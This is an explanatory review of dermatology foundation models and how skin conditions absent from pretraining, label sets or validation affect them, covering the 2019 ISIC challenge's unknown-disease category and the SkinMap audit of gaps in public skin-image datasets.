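# Foundation models in dermatology and skin conditions absent from their training data

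## What dermatology foundation models are and how a condition can be missing from them

A dermatology foundation model is a large neural network that learns general features of skin from hundreds of thousands or millions of images. Developers then adapt it to particular tasks, such as naming a rash or ruling out skin cancer. In the older approach, a team trained a separate network for each task on images labelled by experts. Skin images are plentiful but expert labels are expensive, so developers train foundation models mostly on unlabelled images.

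No collection of images covers every skin disease. *DermFM-Zero* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model, one of the broadest so far, covers over 400 of more than 2,000 conditions. A system built on such a model will encounter some diseases that were absent from its training and others that were included but that it has no way to name. How it fails depends on the stage at which the disease was left out.

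### How developers build and adapt a model

Training begins with pretraining, which in dermatology is usually self-supervised. The developers hide part of an image and train the network to predict the hidden part from the rest, so the correct answers come from the images themselves.

A compact recent example comes from Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu (2026), in *ADAPT*. They took a network that had already trained on everyday photographs and continued its training on 121,186 skin images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection. The method runs two copies of the network side by side. One copy, the teacher, receives a complete image. The other, the student, receives a wide crop and a small crop of the same image, each with 75% of its squares masked. Both copies turn what they receive into lists of numbers, called features, and training adjusts the student until its features match the teacher's.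 The mismatch between two lists a and b is d(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b), which is zero when they point in the same direction. The full training objective adds up three such mismatches:

L = L_token + ½ (L_global + L_local)

The first term compares the two copies region by region at the masked positions. The other two terms compare the student's summary of each masked crop with the teacher's summary of the whole picture. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, used a related method on a much larger scale, training their model PanDerm on two million images with half of each image masked.

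This training loop uses no diagnoses, so the developers don't need labels and often cannot tell which diseases their images show.

The types of image in a dataset also affect which conditions it includes. Dermoscopy captures the skin through an illuminated magnifying lens and shows structures in a mole that an ordinary clinical photograph does not. Of the ADAPT images, 113,087 are dermoscopic and only 8,099 are clinical photographs, so a rash that doctors photograph with an ordinary camera is unlikely to appear among them.

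Some developers add a stage in which the model learns from images paired with text. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2025) built *Derm1M*, the largest public set of such pairs for dermatology. They searched YouTube, medical papers, forums and teaching materials for skin images, then matched each image with its caption or, for videos, with the narration spoken at that moment. The set has 1,029,761 pairs but only 403,563 images, because the team wrote two or three versions of the text for each image. Training on pairs makes the model's features for an image and its own text more similar, and its features for mismatched images and texts less similar.

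The team took its search terms from existing literature and datasets, so it was unlikely to find diseases that those sources neglect. It also matched the disease names in the text to a standard list of 407 labels, accepting the closest label whenever the similarity score passed 0.7. A disease outside the list could therefore be given another disease's label, even if its own name remained elsewhere in the caption.

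Other image-text models were trained on far less data. According to the review in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), MONET was trained on just over 100,000 image-text pairs, and SkinGPT-4, which connects skin images to a language model that writes answers, was trained on about 52,000 images.

Pretraining leaves a network that produces features and no diagnoses. Developers have several ways of getting from one to the other:

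- **Fine-tuning** continues the training on labelled examples of the task and changes weights throughout the network.
- **A linear probe** leaves the network as it is and trains only a simple classifier on its output features. For PanDerm, Yan and colleagues found that probes did about as well as full fine-tuning, and they kept fine-tuning for the harder tasks.
- **Zero-shot classification** uses no labelled examples. The developer writes a list of condition names, and the model picks the name whose text best matches the image.

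Fine-tuning and linear probes normally produce a closed-set classifier, a model that must choose one of a fixed list of answers for every image. A zero-shot model also chooses from a list, but a user can add an answer by typing a few words, whereas a probe would need new labelled cases.

### The long tail of skin disease

A few skin conditions account for most patients, and many others account for the rest. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) at Google studied 14,427 teledermatology cases, which dermatologists diagnose from photographs sent by another clinic. The cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. About 80% of them involved one of 26 conditions, including acne, eczema, psoriasis and melanoma. Another 199 conditions made up the remaining 20%, and some of those appeared in only one case.

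Even counting that tail, the dataset holds only 225 conditions, so if there are around 2,000 in all of dermatology, nearly nine in ten never appeared in it. Public labeled datasets cover even fewer. In the Derm1M paper, Yan and colleagues count 7 labels in HAM10000 (a standard collection of dermoscopic images), 23 in DermNet and 198 in SD-198, compared with 390 in their own dataset.

These totals are imprecise. The PanDerm paper gives over 1,000 known diagnoses and the DermFM-Zero paper, from much the same group, gives over 2,000, presumably because they divide diseases into subtypes more or less finely. Counts of the conditions a model covers are imprecise too. The published list of conditions in DermFM-Zero's pretraining data has separate entries for "sweet syndrome" and "sweet's syndrome", and for "dariers disease" and "darier-white disease". It also includes entries that are not diseases,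 such as "phototherapy" and "no definitive diagnosis", so the number of distinct diseases must be somewhat smaller than the number of entries.

### Three kinds of absence

A condition is absent from pretraining if the data that first trained the model contained no image or text about it. It is absent from the label set if the deployed system cannot give it as an answer, even if the pretraining data included it. It is absent from validation if the cases researchers used to measure the system's accuracy did not include it.

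Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis (SJS/TEN) are an example of how these can differ. They are two degrees of severity of the same life-threatening reaction, usually to a medicine, in which the skin blisters and peels away. Together they affect about two to seven people per million each year.

| System | Pretraining | Label set | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermFM-Zero, zero-shot, on the DAFFODIL-5 images | Present | Present | Present |
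| DermFM-Zero with a linear probe for HAM10000 | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Google's 2021 classifier | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| DermFM-Zero with the name typed in, after tests on skin cancer only (hypothetical) | Present | Present | Absent |

DermFM-Zero's pretraining list includes Stevens-Johnson syndrome, and SJS/TEN is one of the five classes in the DAFFODIL-5 dataset, with its own test images. Yan and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the same model's features for HAM10000, which has seven possible answers: actinic keratosis, basal cell carcinoma, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma, melanoma, mole and vascular lesion. The pretrained network is the same, but this version would have to classify a patient with SJS/TEN as having one of these seven kinds of spot or lump.

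In Google's system, SJS/TEN had no label of its own, and Roy and colleagues placed it only in the validation set, the cases they used to choose the system's settings. The accuracy figures come from a separate test set. Nobody can tell whether SJS/TEN was in the pretraining data, because the 271,433 images used to pretrain some of the networks had no labels. Most of those images came from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

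The hypothetical case in the last row is the easiest to overlook. A user of a zero-shot model can add any disease to its list of names, and the model will start to return that name for some patients. Unless someone has tested the model on that disease, no one can tell how often the name is right.

The remedies also differ in how much work they take. Developers can fill a gap in validation by collecting test cases. For a gap in the label set, they need to add a new name or some labelled examples, and the pretrained features may work well enough for the new condition even if pretraining never included it. For a gap in pretraining, they need to find images of a disease that few clinics see and then train the network further.

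### Missing, rare and unfamiliar

Whether a condition is missing from a model's training data depends on the data the team gathered, not simply on how rare the condition is. SJS/TEN is extremely rare, but DermFM-Zero's training data includes it. Common diseases are often missing. HAM10000's seven diagnostic categories leave out eczema and psoriasis. Google's set of unfamiliar test conditions includes rosacea, shingles and chickenpox, none of which is rare, because the dataset held fewer than 100 cases of each. A disease that is scarce in Californian teledermatology may be routine in a children's clinic or in another country.

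A new disease is also a different problem from a new camera, clinic or skin tone, where the diagnosis is on the model's list but the picture looks unfamiliar. Sağlam and colleagues note that a lesion's appearance varies with the device, imaging protocol, body site and patient population, and they cite evidence that accuracy falls on images from new sources and on skin tones that are scarce in the training data. Image type also mattered in their own tests. The Derm7pt dataset has a dermoscopic image and a clinical photograph of each lesion. DINOv3, a general image model that the team had pretrained further on its skin images, had a macro F1 of 0.724 on the dermoscopic images and 0.538 on the photographs, after separate fine-tuning for each. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each condition, then counts every condition equally. On another dataset, MRA-MIDAS, scores were higher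 on the photographs (0.859) than on the dermoscopic images (0.745).

A disease missing from the training data is harder to detect in a familiar kind of picture than a change of camera is. Roy and colleagues call such an image near-OOD, where OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. A rash the model was not trained on may differ from eczema only in the shape of its edges, whereas a photograph of a chair differs from skin images in almost every way. Roy and colleagues criticise earlier tests on dermoscopic images, both because good lighting and magnification make the task easier and because dermatoscopes are rare outside dermatology clinics. In their own test, the familiar and unfamiliar conditions came from the same collection of cases, and each split had a similar mix of skin types. If all the unfamiliar conditions in a test came from one new hospital, a method that scores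 how unfamiliar an image is could do well by detecting that hospital's lighting.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a classifier that can answer only "melanoma" or "mole" is tested on 100 photographs, 10 of melanoma and 90 of harmless moles. It gets 8 melanomas and 81 moles right. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it catches, is 8/10 = 0.8. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears, is 81/90 = 0.9. Its accuracy is 89%, slightly lower than the 90% a program would score by answering "mole" every time.

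Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It is the share of cases the classifier names correctly for each condition, averaged over all conditions, which here is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. The program that always answers "mole" gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

These figures depend on where the developer sets the cut-off between "melanoma" and "mole", but AUROC does not. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 10 melanomas and 90 moles form 900 pairs of one melanoma and one mole. If the melanoma scores higher in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.9.

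The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. Yan and colleagues tested six zero-shot models on 4,969 dermoscopic images, very few of them melanomas. CLIP, a general model trained on internet images and captions, had a weighted F1 of 0.946, a measure that weights each condition by its number of cases and so mostly reflected performance on benign lesions. Its sensitivity was 0.034, so it missed almost every melanoma. DermLIP, which was trained on Derm1M, had the lowest weighted F1 of the six, 0.762, and the highest sensitivity, 0.863. A good AUROC can also mislead. On the same images, a linear probe on PanDerm's features had an AUROC of 0.892 but a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5. It ranked melanomas above benign lesions most of the time, but its cut-off was so high that it classified every image as benign.

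None of these measures accounts for a disease that is missing from the test. Suppose the test also included five photographs of Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer. The classifier would get all five wrong because it can only answer "melanoma" or "mole". Accuracy would fall from 89% to 85%, and balanced accuracy, now averaged over three conditions, would fall from 0.85 to 0.57. If the developers never collect those five photographs, the published figures remain 89% and 0.85, but patients with Merkel cell carcinoma still get the same wrong answers.

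## The 2019 ISIC challenge: classifiers shown diseases they had not been trained on

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs the image archive mentioned above, deliberately included photographs of diseases absent from the training data in the test for its public competition. ISIC has held these contests since 2016, with teams submitting software that labels skin images. It reports that by 2018 the leading algorithms consistently outperformed clinicians who labelled the same images. The 2018 contest had seven categories, all of them in the training data.

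The 2019 contest came before dermatology foundation models. Most leading entrants took networks pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned them on the contest's images, so their results are a baseline for later models such as PanDerm.

### The test

ISIC (2019) released 25,331 dermoscopic images in eight categories: melanoma, mole, basal cell carcinoma (a common cancer that rarely spreads), squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis (a rough patch of sun damage that can turn cancerous), benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesion. The test set had 8,238 images and a ninth category, "none of the others", for diseases that were not in the training images.

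Most of the images came from two hospitals. The Vienna images, HAM10000, were the 2018 benchmark, and their curators had centred and cropped each lesion. The Barcelona images, BCN20000, include lesions on nails and in the mouth, lesions too large for the lens, and lesions with little pigment.

*Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (Ma, Han and Liu, 2026) counts 2,047 images in the ninth category, a quarter of the test set. *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) breaks down 2,040 of them by type. The largest group, 632 images, is "nonprimary" melanoma, which presumably means melanoma that had spread or come back. The rest are mostly benign growths, scars and inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis.

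### How a ninth disease gets a confident wrong name

A closed-set classifier first gives each possible answer a raw score, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores z into shares p that add up to one:

p(answer) = exp(z of that answer) / sum of exp(z) over all eight answers

Suppose someone gives an eight-answer classifier a picture of a pink scar, and it produces these (invented) raw scores:

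| Answer | Raw score z | exp(z) | Share p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 4.0 | 54.6 | 68% |
| Actinic keratosis | 2.5 | 12.2 | 15% |
| Melanoma | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3% |
| Benign keratosis | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3% |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2% |
| Mole | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1% |
| Vascular lesion | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1% |

The exponentials add up to 80.3, and 54.6/80.3 is 68%. Because "scar" has no row, the probabilities of the eight diseases must add up to 100%, and the classifier labels the scar a probable cancer.

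The 68% also doesn't measure how well the picture matches basal cell carcinoma in absolute terms, because it depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. Adding 6 to every raw score, as might happen with a textbook carcinoma, multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The factor also cancels when 6 is subtracted from every score, so a picture that resembles none of the eight diseases can still get 68%.

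An obvious fix is to reject any image whose highest share is too low. Ma and colleagues' own model does this by assigning an image to the unknown category if no answer reaches 0.6. The rule works when the classifier spreads its shares thinly over an unfamiliar disease. But it would accept the scar, which scored 68%, and reject a real melanoma that the classifier scored at 50% melanoma and 48% mole.

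### What the algorithms and the dermatologists got right

Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the contest, which 64 teams entered, in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (*The Lancet Digital Health*). For comparison, 18 dermatologists with at least two years of daily dermoscopy labelled 1,269 of the test images in batches of 30, giving 2,460 ratings.

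The dermatologists were right 26% of the time on diseases absent from the algorithms' training data, while the algorithms averaged 6%. The top three algorithms were right only 1% of the time on these diseases, although they beat the dermatologists on most of the diseases in the training data, including basal cell carcinoma (91% against 70%). Over a whole batch, the best algorithm got about 19 images right and the average dermatologist about 16, so a single overall score would have favoured the algorithm.

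The dermatologists' 26% is also poor, probably in part because of the set-up. They worked from still images outside a clinical setting, and they had practised only on images from the training set, which included none of the untrained diseases.

When shown diseases they had not been trained on, the 25 best algorithms put 11% of the images in the ninth category. Combalia and colleagues compare this with guessing among nine answers. The comparison is slightly harsh, because the algorithms put only 1.8% of moles there. But they also put 8.1% of squamous cell carcinomas there, so the category did little to separate unfamiliar diseases from difficult familiar ones.

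The classifiers labeled 47.1% of the images of diseases they had not been trained on as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. The wrong labels reflected how the conditions looked. In the table, the image counts come from Hernández-Pérez and colleagues and the rates from Combalia and colleagues.

| Untrained group | Images | Called basal cell carcinoma | Called melanoma | Called any cancer | Called "none of the others" |
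|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scars | 395 | 44% | 8% | 57% | 10% |
| Normal variants, such as darker patches | 116 | 13% | 31% | 53% | 12% |
| Inflammatory disease | 375 | 36% | 3% | 48% | 10% |
| Benign growths | 422 | 28% | 6% | 39% | 11% |
| Infections | 68 | 12% | 7% | 30% | 14% |

Scars and inflamed skin are mostly pink, as basal cell carcinomas are, while the normal variants include dark patches that can look like melanoma.

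Diseases absent from the training data explain only part of the drop in accuracy between the Vienna and Barcelona images. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy was 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona ones. Combalia and colleagues also report that the median over all entries was 68% on Vienna, 49% on Barcelona without the unfamiliar diseases, and 42% on Barcelona with them. Of the 26 points lost, roughly 19 came from harder pictures of familiar diseases and 7 from the unfamiliar ones.

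### Why entrants had little reason to solve the ninth category

ISIC ranked teams by balanced accuracy over the nine categories. The organisers wanted to reward specific diagnoses, which they considered closer to how a dermatologist is evaluated. But the diseases absent from training made up a quarter of the images and counted for only a ninth of the score, so a team that ignored them could still reach 88.9%.

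Trying to catch them could even cost points. Suppose a team adds a filter that moves doubtful images into the ninth category. It catches a share u of the untrained images and, in each trained category, spoils a share of answers that used to be right, l₁ to l₈. The score changes by

(u − (l₁ + l₂ + … + l₈)) / 9

The filter therefore raises the score only if its catch rate exceeds the sum of the losses in the eight trained categories. If it catches 20% of the images from outside those categories and makes a further 3% wrong in each trained category, the score changes by (20 − 24)/9, a loss of about 0.4 points. The score falls even though the filter would correct about 410 images and make about 190 wrong.

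Entrants also could not measure the gain in advance. The training data had no images of diseases outside the training categories, and the practice set was about 100 images that ISIC provided only for checks such as file format.

The winning team, Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues (2019), report in *Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data* that they built a stand-in ninth category for untrained conditions from 353 of their own images of healthy skin, warts, cysts, angiomas and other benign changes. However, angiomas belong to the contest's vascular category, and the team's list names neither scars nor inflammatory disease. The team left the 353 images out of their internal tests because they didn't know whether the images resembled those in the contest's ninth category, so they could measure only how adding the category affected accuracy on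 the eight trained diseases. In one of their smaller networks, it lowered average accuracy on those diseases from 66.7% to 65.8%, a difference well within the variation between test runs.

On the official test, the ninth category's AUROC was 0.775, so the network tended to give higher ninth-category scores to images of conditions it had not been trained on. But that score was almost never the highest of the nine, and the network identified 0.3% of these images by the team's own calculation and 1.6% by Combalia and colleagues'. A second version that also used the patient's age, sex and lesion site had a lower AUROC, 0.612. The stand-in images lacked this information, and Gessert and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate missing information with the ninth category.

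The team still won, with an official score of 63.6% against the runner-up's 60.7% on the ISIC leaderboard. Its internal average over eight categories was 72.5%, which would fall to 64.4% if a ninth category scored zero, very close to the official result.

Pacheco, Ali and Trappenberg (2019) tried two filters in *Skin cancer detection based on deep learning and entropy*. They understood from a message on the contest forum that the ninth category held only images of skin, so for one filter they cut 1,239 patches of plain skin out of the training images and trained a network to tell skin from lesions. The network was 99% accurate on their own test patches and flagged 45 of the 8,238 contest images.

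Their other filter used entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is low when the classifier gives one answer nearly all the probability and high when it divides the probability among several. The team set cut-offs for each disease from its validation images. At first the filter rejected many true lesions, because the classifier often splits probability between similar diseases such as melanoma and mole. They added a check that compared each image's eight probabilities with the average pattern for right and wrong answers. The revised filter flagged 944 or 579 images, depending on which networks they combined, but without the test labels they couldn't tell which flags were right. The fourth-placed entry on the leaderboard appears to be theirs, although their paper claims third place. The entry's description mentions the skin-patch method, which flagged almost nothing.

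Other teams tried thresholds, anomaly detectors and methods that measure distance from the centre of each known disease, but none of these solved the problem. Google's researchers later trained a detector on a much wider range of unfamiliar diseases.

### Needless biopsies and missed cancers

Combalia and colleagues warn that 47% of the benign lesions of types absent from the training data might have been biopsied if doctors had followed the algorithms. Nearly a third of the Barcelona list is melanoma, but the published rate seems to exclude those images. Averaging the rates at which the algorithms classified the five benign groups as cancer, weighted by image count, gives 47.4%, close to the published 47.1%. The figure is probably a fair estimate of false alarms on benign disease, at least in clinics like these two.

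The five-group analysis has no row for nonprimary melanoma, so it doesn't show how often the algorithms missed these cancers by giving the 632 images a benign diagnosis. Images of benign conditions absent from the training data offer only a rough idea. The algorithms classified about 27% of them as a mole, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma or vascular lesion. If they did the same with unfamiliar cancers, more than one in four patients with such a cancer would be falsely reassured. There is no strong reason to expect the same rate, since a cancer may look quite different from a scar.

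A needless biopsy means a small wound, some expense and an anxious wait. A missed melanoma can be fatal, and ISIC puts survival above 95% when doctors find the disease early. For an individual patient, it is therefore safer for a tool to mistake an unfamiliar lesion for cancer than to miss a cancer. Even if the tool names the wrong cancer, its answer can lead to a biopsy that identifies the right one. But scars and eczema are far more common than melanoma, so a tool that sent half of them for biopsy would overload the clinics it was supposed to relieve.

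Referring the case to a doctor would reduce both harms, but the contest's scoring did not account for referral. Of the melanomas in the trained category, the 25 best algorithms labelled 14% as moles and 2.8% as "none of the others". The scoring treated both errors as equally wrong, although in a clinic the second could send the patient to a dermatologist.

These errors may be larger or smaller in other settings. The images came from skin cancer clinics, probably represented patients of few ethnicities, and had no skin-tone labels. Combalia and colleagues also note that their results depend heavily on the training data.

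### After 2019

None of ISIC's later contests kept a category for diseases absent from the training data. The 2020 contest asked entrants to identify melanoma, and its data labelled images only as melanoma or benign, as *Self-supervision for medical image classification* (2023) describes. With two labels, every unfamiliar disease still falls under one of them, and a program gets no credit for recognising that the disease is unfamiliar. The 2024 contest also asked entrants to detect skin cancer, using 400,000 small crops from whole-body photographs.

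ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark*, which opened in August 2025, comes closest to the 2019 challenge. It has 5,240 training lesions, 479 test lesions and eleven categories, all of which appear in training. The test includes specific diagnoses that the training set lacks, mostly within two catch-all categories for other benign and other malignant growths. The malignant category includes Merkel cell carcinoma. A program can therefore correctly classify a cancer absent from its training data as "other malignant", which is more useful to a patient than "none of the others". A program may also give all eleven categories low scores, but no category gives credit for this.

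The 2019 test is still the contest series' only direct measure of whether classifiers can detect diseases absent from their training data, and its labels stayed private after the contest closed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) worked around this by removing dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, the two smallest categories, from the training images and using them as the unknown diseases. It also tested on SD-198, but those images come mostly from phones and ordinary cameras, so a detector could pick them out by image type alone.

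## The SkinMap audit: which conditions and patients are missing from public skin images

ISIC deliberately left diseases out of its 2019 training images, but most gaps in training data are accidental, and finding them requires looking across many collections at once. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues at the University of Basel and partner institutions built SkinMap, an archive drawn from 29 public datasets, to look for missing patients and diseases. They described it in *Auditing a Scientific Field through its Representations* (2025), posted the full method as a preprint in January 2026, and published the study in *Nature Communications* that December.

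Three sources supply 83% of the archive's 1,135,082 images: Derm1M (412,038), ISIC's 2024 contest (401,059 crops), and open-access medical papers (126,284). PASSION, a collection of images of children's skin disease from sub-Saharan Africa, has 4,145 images, and DermaCon-IN, from India, has 5,450. Together they make up less than 1% of the archive.

### One map for 29 datasets

The datasets use different names for the same disease, and many don't record a patient's age or skin type, so the team could not just add up the labels. They translated the labels into one vocabulary and wrote a short caption for each image from the details available. Then they trained eleven networks from scratch on the archive, eight on images paired with captions and three on images alone. They joined the features from all eleven networks and compressed them into one list of 1,024 numbers per image.

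That list works like a set of map coordinates, and the distance between two images is 1 − cos, as in ADAPT's training.

Because the team trained the networks from scratch, the map does not inherit the biases of general photo models, but the networks could learn to tell diseases apart only from diseases in the archive. In a test on DDI, a Stanford dataset of 656 images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, the combined features scored a macro F1 of 0.09 for naming the disease, compared with 0.04 for PanDerm's features and 0.01 for guessing. DDI has many diseases and few images of each, which makes any score low, but an image's position on the map is clearly only a rough guide to its exact diagnosis.

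### Which patients are missing

To count patients by skin type, age, sex and origin, the team trained linear probes on the images that had these details and used the probes to infer them for the rest. Skin type is graded on the Fitzpatrick scale, from I (very pale) to VI (the darkest). Fewer than 3% of the images came with a skin type, so nearly all the skin-type figures are inferences.

The preprint and the team's project page give different results. The last column is the worldwide baseline that the team used for comparison.

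| Group | Preprint | Project page | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick V–VI | 5.8% | 11.0% | 43.8% |
| Children | 3.0% | 2.3% | 31.2% |

The team probably reran the analysis with revised networks, since its image search results changed too. The share of dark skin in the images nearly doubled between the versions, so neither figure is precise. Even the higher figure is a quarter of the worldwide share, and the share of children is less than a tenth of their worldwide share.

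The probes' accuracy varied a lot between datasets. On DDI, which sorts skin into three broad groups, they scored a macro F1 of 0.76. On PAD-UFES-20, a set of Brazilian smartphone photographs, they scored 0.29, where guessing would score 0.20. Most errors fell between neighbouring skin types, but confusing types IV and V moves an image into or out of the group the audit counts. Dermatologists also find the task hard. Gröger and colleagues found that five dermatologists who labelled the same 150 cases agreed with the probes more often than with one another.

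The SkinMap team argues that the unlabelled images do not contain a more diverse population, because children make up 2.8% of the images with a recorded age and 3.0% once missing ages are inferred. This is weak evidence, since a probe fitted to the labelled images can reproduce their mix of patients when it infers labels for the rest.

The preprint calls the group of children with the darkest skin "effectively empty". That seems too strong, since many of the PASSION images presumably belong there, but the group is certainly very small. PASSION covers eczema, fungal infections, scabies and impetigo (a contagious bacterial infection), all of which are common. A foundation model could have been trained on thousands of pictures of eczema and almost none that look like the eczema clinicians see in children in Malawi.

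### What each year's new images add

The team then measured how much new datasets add to the old ones. For each image released in a given year, they found its k nearest neighbours among all images from earlier years and averaged the distances:

novelty of an image = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

A new image scores 0.15, for example, if its three nearest older images are at distances 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The year's novelty is the average score of its images.

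Scores of this kind tend to fall as an archive grows, because every new image has more potential neighbours. To correct for this, the team drew the same number of images at random from the earlier years, scored them in the same way, and repeated the draw 200 times. If the new images average 0.15 and the random samples of old ones average 0.12, the ratio is 1.25, and the new release adds some variety that the earlier images lacked. A ratio near 1 means the release adds about as much variety as a random sample of existing images.

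The number of images has grown exponentially, but Gröger and colleagues report that novelty levelled off around the early 2020s and that the range of diagnosis codes also flattened. They matched labels to ICD-10, the international list of disease codes, and found that growths such as moles and skin cancers dominate the releases from 2022 to 2025.

Some codes appear in only one year. The archive has 35 images of scarlet fever, all from 2020, and 41 under the code for pattern baldness, all from 2016. Baldness is common, so this may partly reflect how the team assigned the codes, since another dataset's images of the same condition could be under a neighbouring code. The archive also has 34 images coded as tumours of the abdominal lining, which is unexpected in a skin archive. The codes are good enough to show broad trends, but they are unreliable evidence that any one disease is missing.

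Novelty is also a poor way to detect rare diseases, because it is averaged over every image in a release. If the 401,059 crops from 2024 had included 50 pictures of a disease new to the archive, each scoring 0.5 while the rest scored 0.1, the year's average would have risen by only 0.00005. A dataset can therefore score as redundant even if it contains the only public images of a condition.

### The gap around nail disease

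To find missing conditions without relying on labels, the team used persistent homology, a method for detecting holes in a cloud of points. For example, given twelve points arranged like the hours on a clock face of radius 1, the method connects every pair within a certain distance of each other and slowly increases that distance. At 0.52, neighbouring hours connect and form a ring. The method fills in any triangle whose corners are all connected, so the hole closes at 1.73, when 12, 4 and 8 o'clock connect. The difference, 1.21, is the hole's persistence. Points scattered evenly over the clock face also form rings, but those close almost as soon as they appear.

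Straight-line distances become noisy in a space with 1,024 dimensions, so the team linked each image to its nearest neighbours and measured distance through this network as if the links were electrical wires. Two images count as close when many short routes join them. The team then ranked the holes by persistence and examined the images around the edges of the highest-ranked ones to work out what was missing.

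The most prominent hole was nail disease. Of about 7,800 nail images, most show psoriasis, fungal infection or unspecified nail disease. Gröger and colleagues list nine conditions that are absent or have fewer than 200 images each. The most dangerous is subungual melanoma, a cancer under the nail. The others are:

- glomus tumours (small, painful growths) and myxoid cysts (fluid-filled lumps)
- koilonychia (spoon-shaped nails), Beau's lines (grooves across the nail) and trachyonychia (rough, sandpaper-like nails)
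- onychogryphosis (thick, curved nails), yellow nail syndrome and habit-tic deformity (ridges caused by picking)

A classifier trained on these nail images would learn few diagnoses besides infection and psoriasis. If it behaved like the 2019 entrants, it would label a nail melanoma as one of these benign conditions.

"Absent or under 200" covers two different situations. A developer with 150 labelled images of a condition might be able to train a linear probe, but a developer with none would have to find patients.

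A hole in the map is also indirect evidence of a gap in the data. It might be empty because no disease looks like that, or because the networks happened to push two groups of images apart. The evidence for the nail gap is much more convincing than the hole alone would be, because the team compared the gap with a clinical list of nail diseases. Sparse regions are less informative, since the team found mainly bad data in the sparsest ones, such as non-clinical pictures and images with the skin heavily obscured.

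The method can also miss the most troublesome gaps, because persistent homology detects an empty area only if images surround it. A missing disease that looks like eczema would fall inside the crowded eczema region, leaving no hole to detect. Roy and colleagues worried about these near-OOD cases. Comparing diagnosis counts with a full list of skin diseases would be a better way to find them.

The audit covers only public data. PanDerm was trained on two million images, nearly twice as many as SkinMap contains, so many of them must have come from elsewhere. A nail disease missing from SkinMap could still be in a private hospital collection, and outsiders usually cannot check what such a collection contains.

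### When an external test is partly internal

Developers often support a claim of accuracy with an external validation, a test on data from a source that they did not use for training. The test is only as good as the separation between the two sources. To check this, the team measured the Fréchet distance between every pair of datasets, which compares the average position and the spread of their images on the map:

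FD(a, b) = ‖μₐ − μ_b‖² + Tr(Σₐ + Σ_b − 2(ΣₐΣ_b)^½)

Here μ is a dataset's average position, Σ describes how its images spread around that average, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one coordinate, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Two datasets with the same average and spread have a distance of zero.

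The distance between Fitzpatrick17k, a benchmark for comparing accuracy across skin tones, and SkinCAP, a captioned dataset, was close to zero, so the team concluded that SkinCAP is a subset of Fitzpatrick17k. They found a similar link between CAN2000 and CAN5600, two web-sourced sets. The datasets from the 2016 to 2020 ISIC contests formed a cluster.

The archive still counts some of these pictures twice. The team removed repeats by comparing identifiers such as patient and lesion numbers, which cannot catch copies that another group has renamed. The total of 1,135,082 "unique" images therefore includes SkinCAP's 4,000 images as well as Fitzpatrick17k's. Two other datasets, SD-128 and CAN5600, each contribute exactly 5,619 images, either because of a clerical error or because they contain the same pictures.

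The team reports that extending image search on DDI to the whole archive raised average precision over the top ten results from 0.16 to 0.93. They credit the wider range of similar cases. If another dataset in the archive contains copies of DDI's images, part of the gain would come from finding the same photograph again.

A small Fréchet distance doesn't prove that two datasets share images. The 2019 ISIC images in SkinMap come mostly from Barcelona and the 2020 ones mostly from Australia, yet the distance between the two sets is small, perhaps because both consist of dermoscopic pictures of moles and skin cancers. A large distance is hard to interpret when a dataset is tiny. The team singles out PH2 and MED-NODE as unusually distinctive, but they have 200 and 170 images, far too few to estimate a spread in 1,024 dimensions.

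Overlap between pretraining and test images can undermine claims about unseen conditions. Suppose a team leaves a disease out of its labelled training examples, then tests the model on 1,000 images of that disease from a second dataset. If 200 of those images were also in the pretraining data, and the model names 95% of these correctly but only 60% of the new ones, the reported accuracy is 67%. Because the disease was present in pretraining, the test measures how well the model reuses what it has already seen. It doesn't show how the model would handle a disease missing from both the pretraining data and the labelled examples. The risk is considerable because so many dermatology datasets draw on the same few online atlases and teaching sites.

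*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reviews model developers' checks for overlap between training and test images in general image datasets. It reports overlap of under 1% for a collection of Instagram pictures, 1% to 5% for a large web collection, and up to 21.5% for some of the tests used on CLIP. Developers often concluded that the overlap barely changed their scores. That may be true for common objects with thousands of test images, but a rare skin disease might have only ten, and three copies of training images among them would be enough to distort the result.

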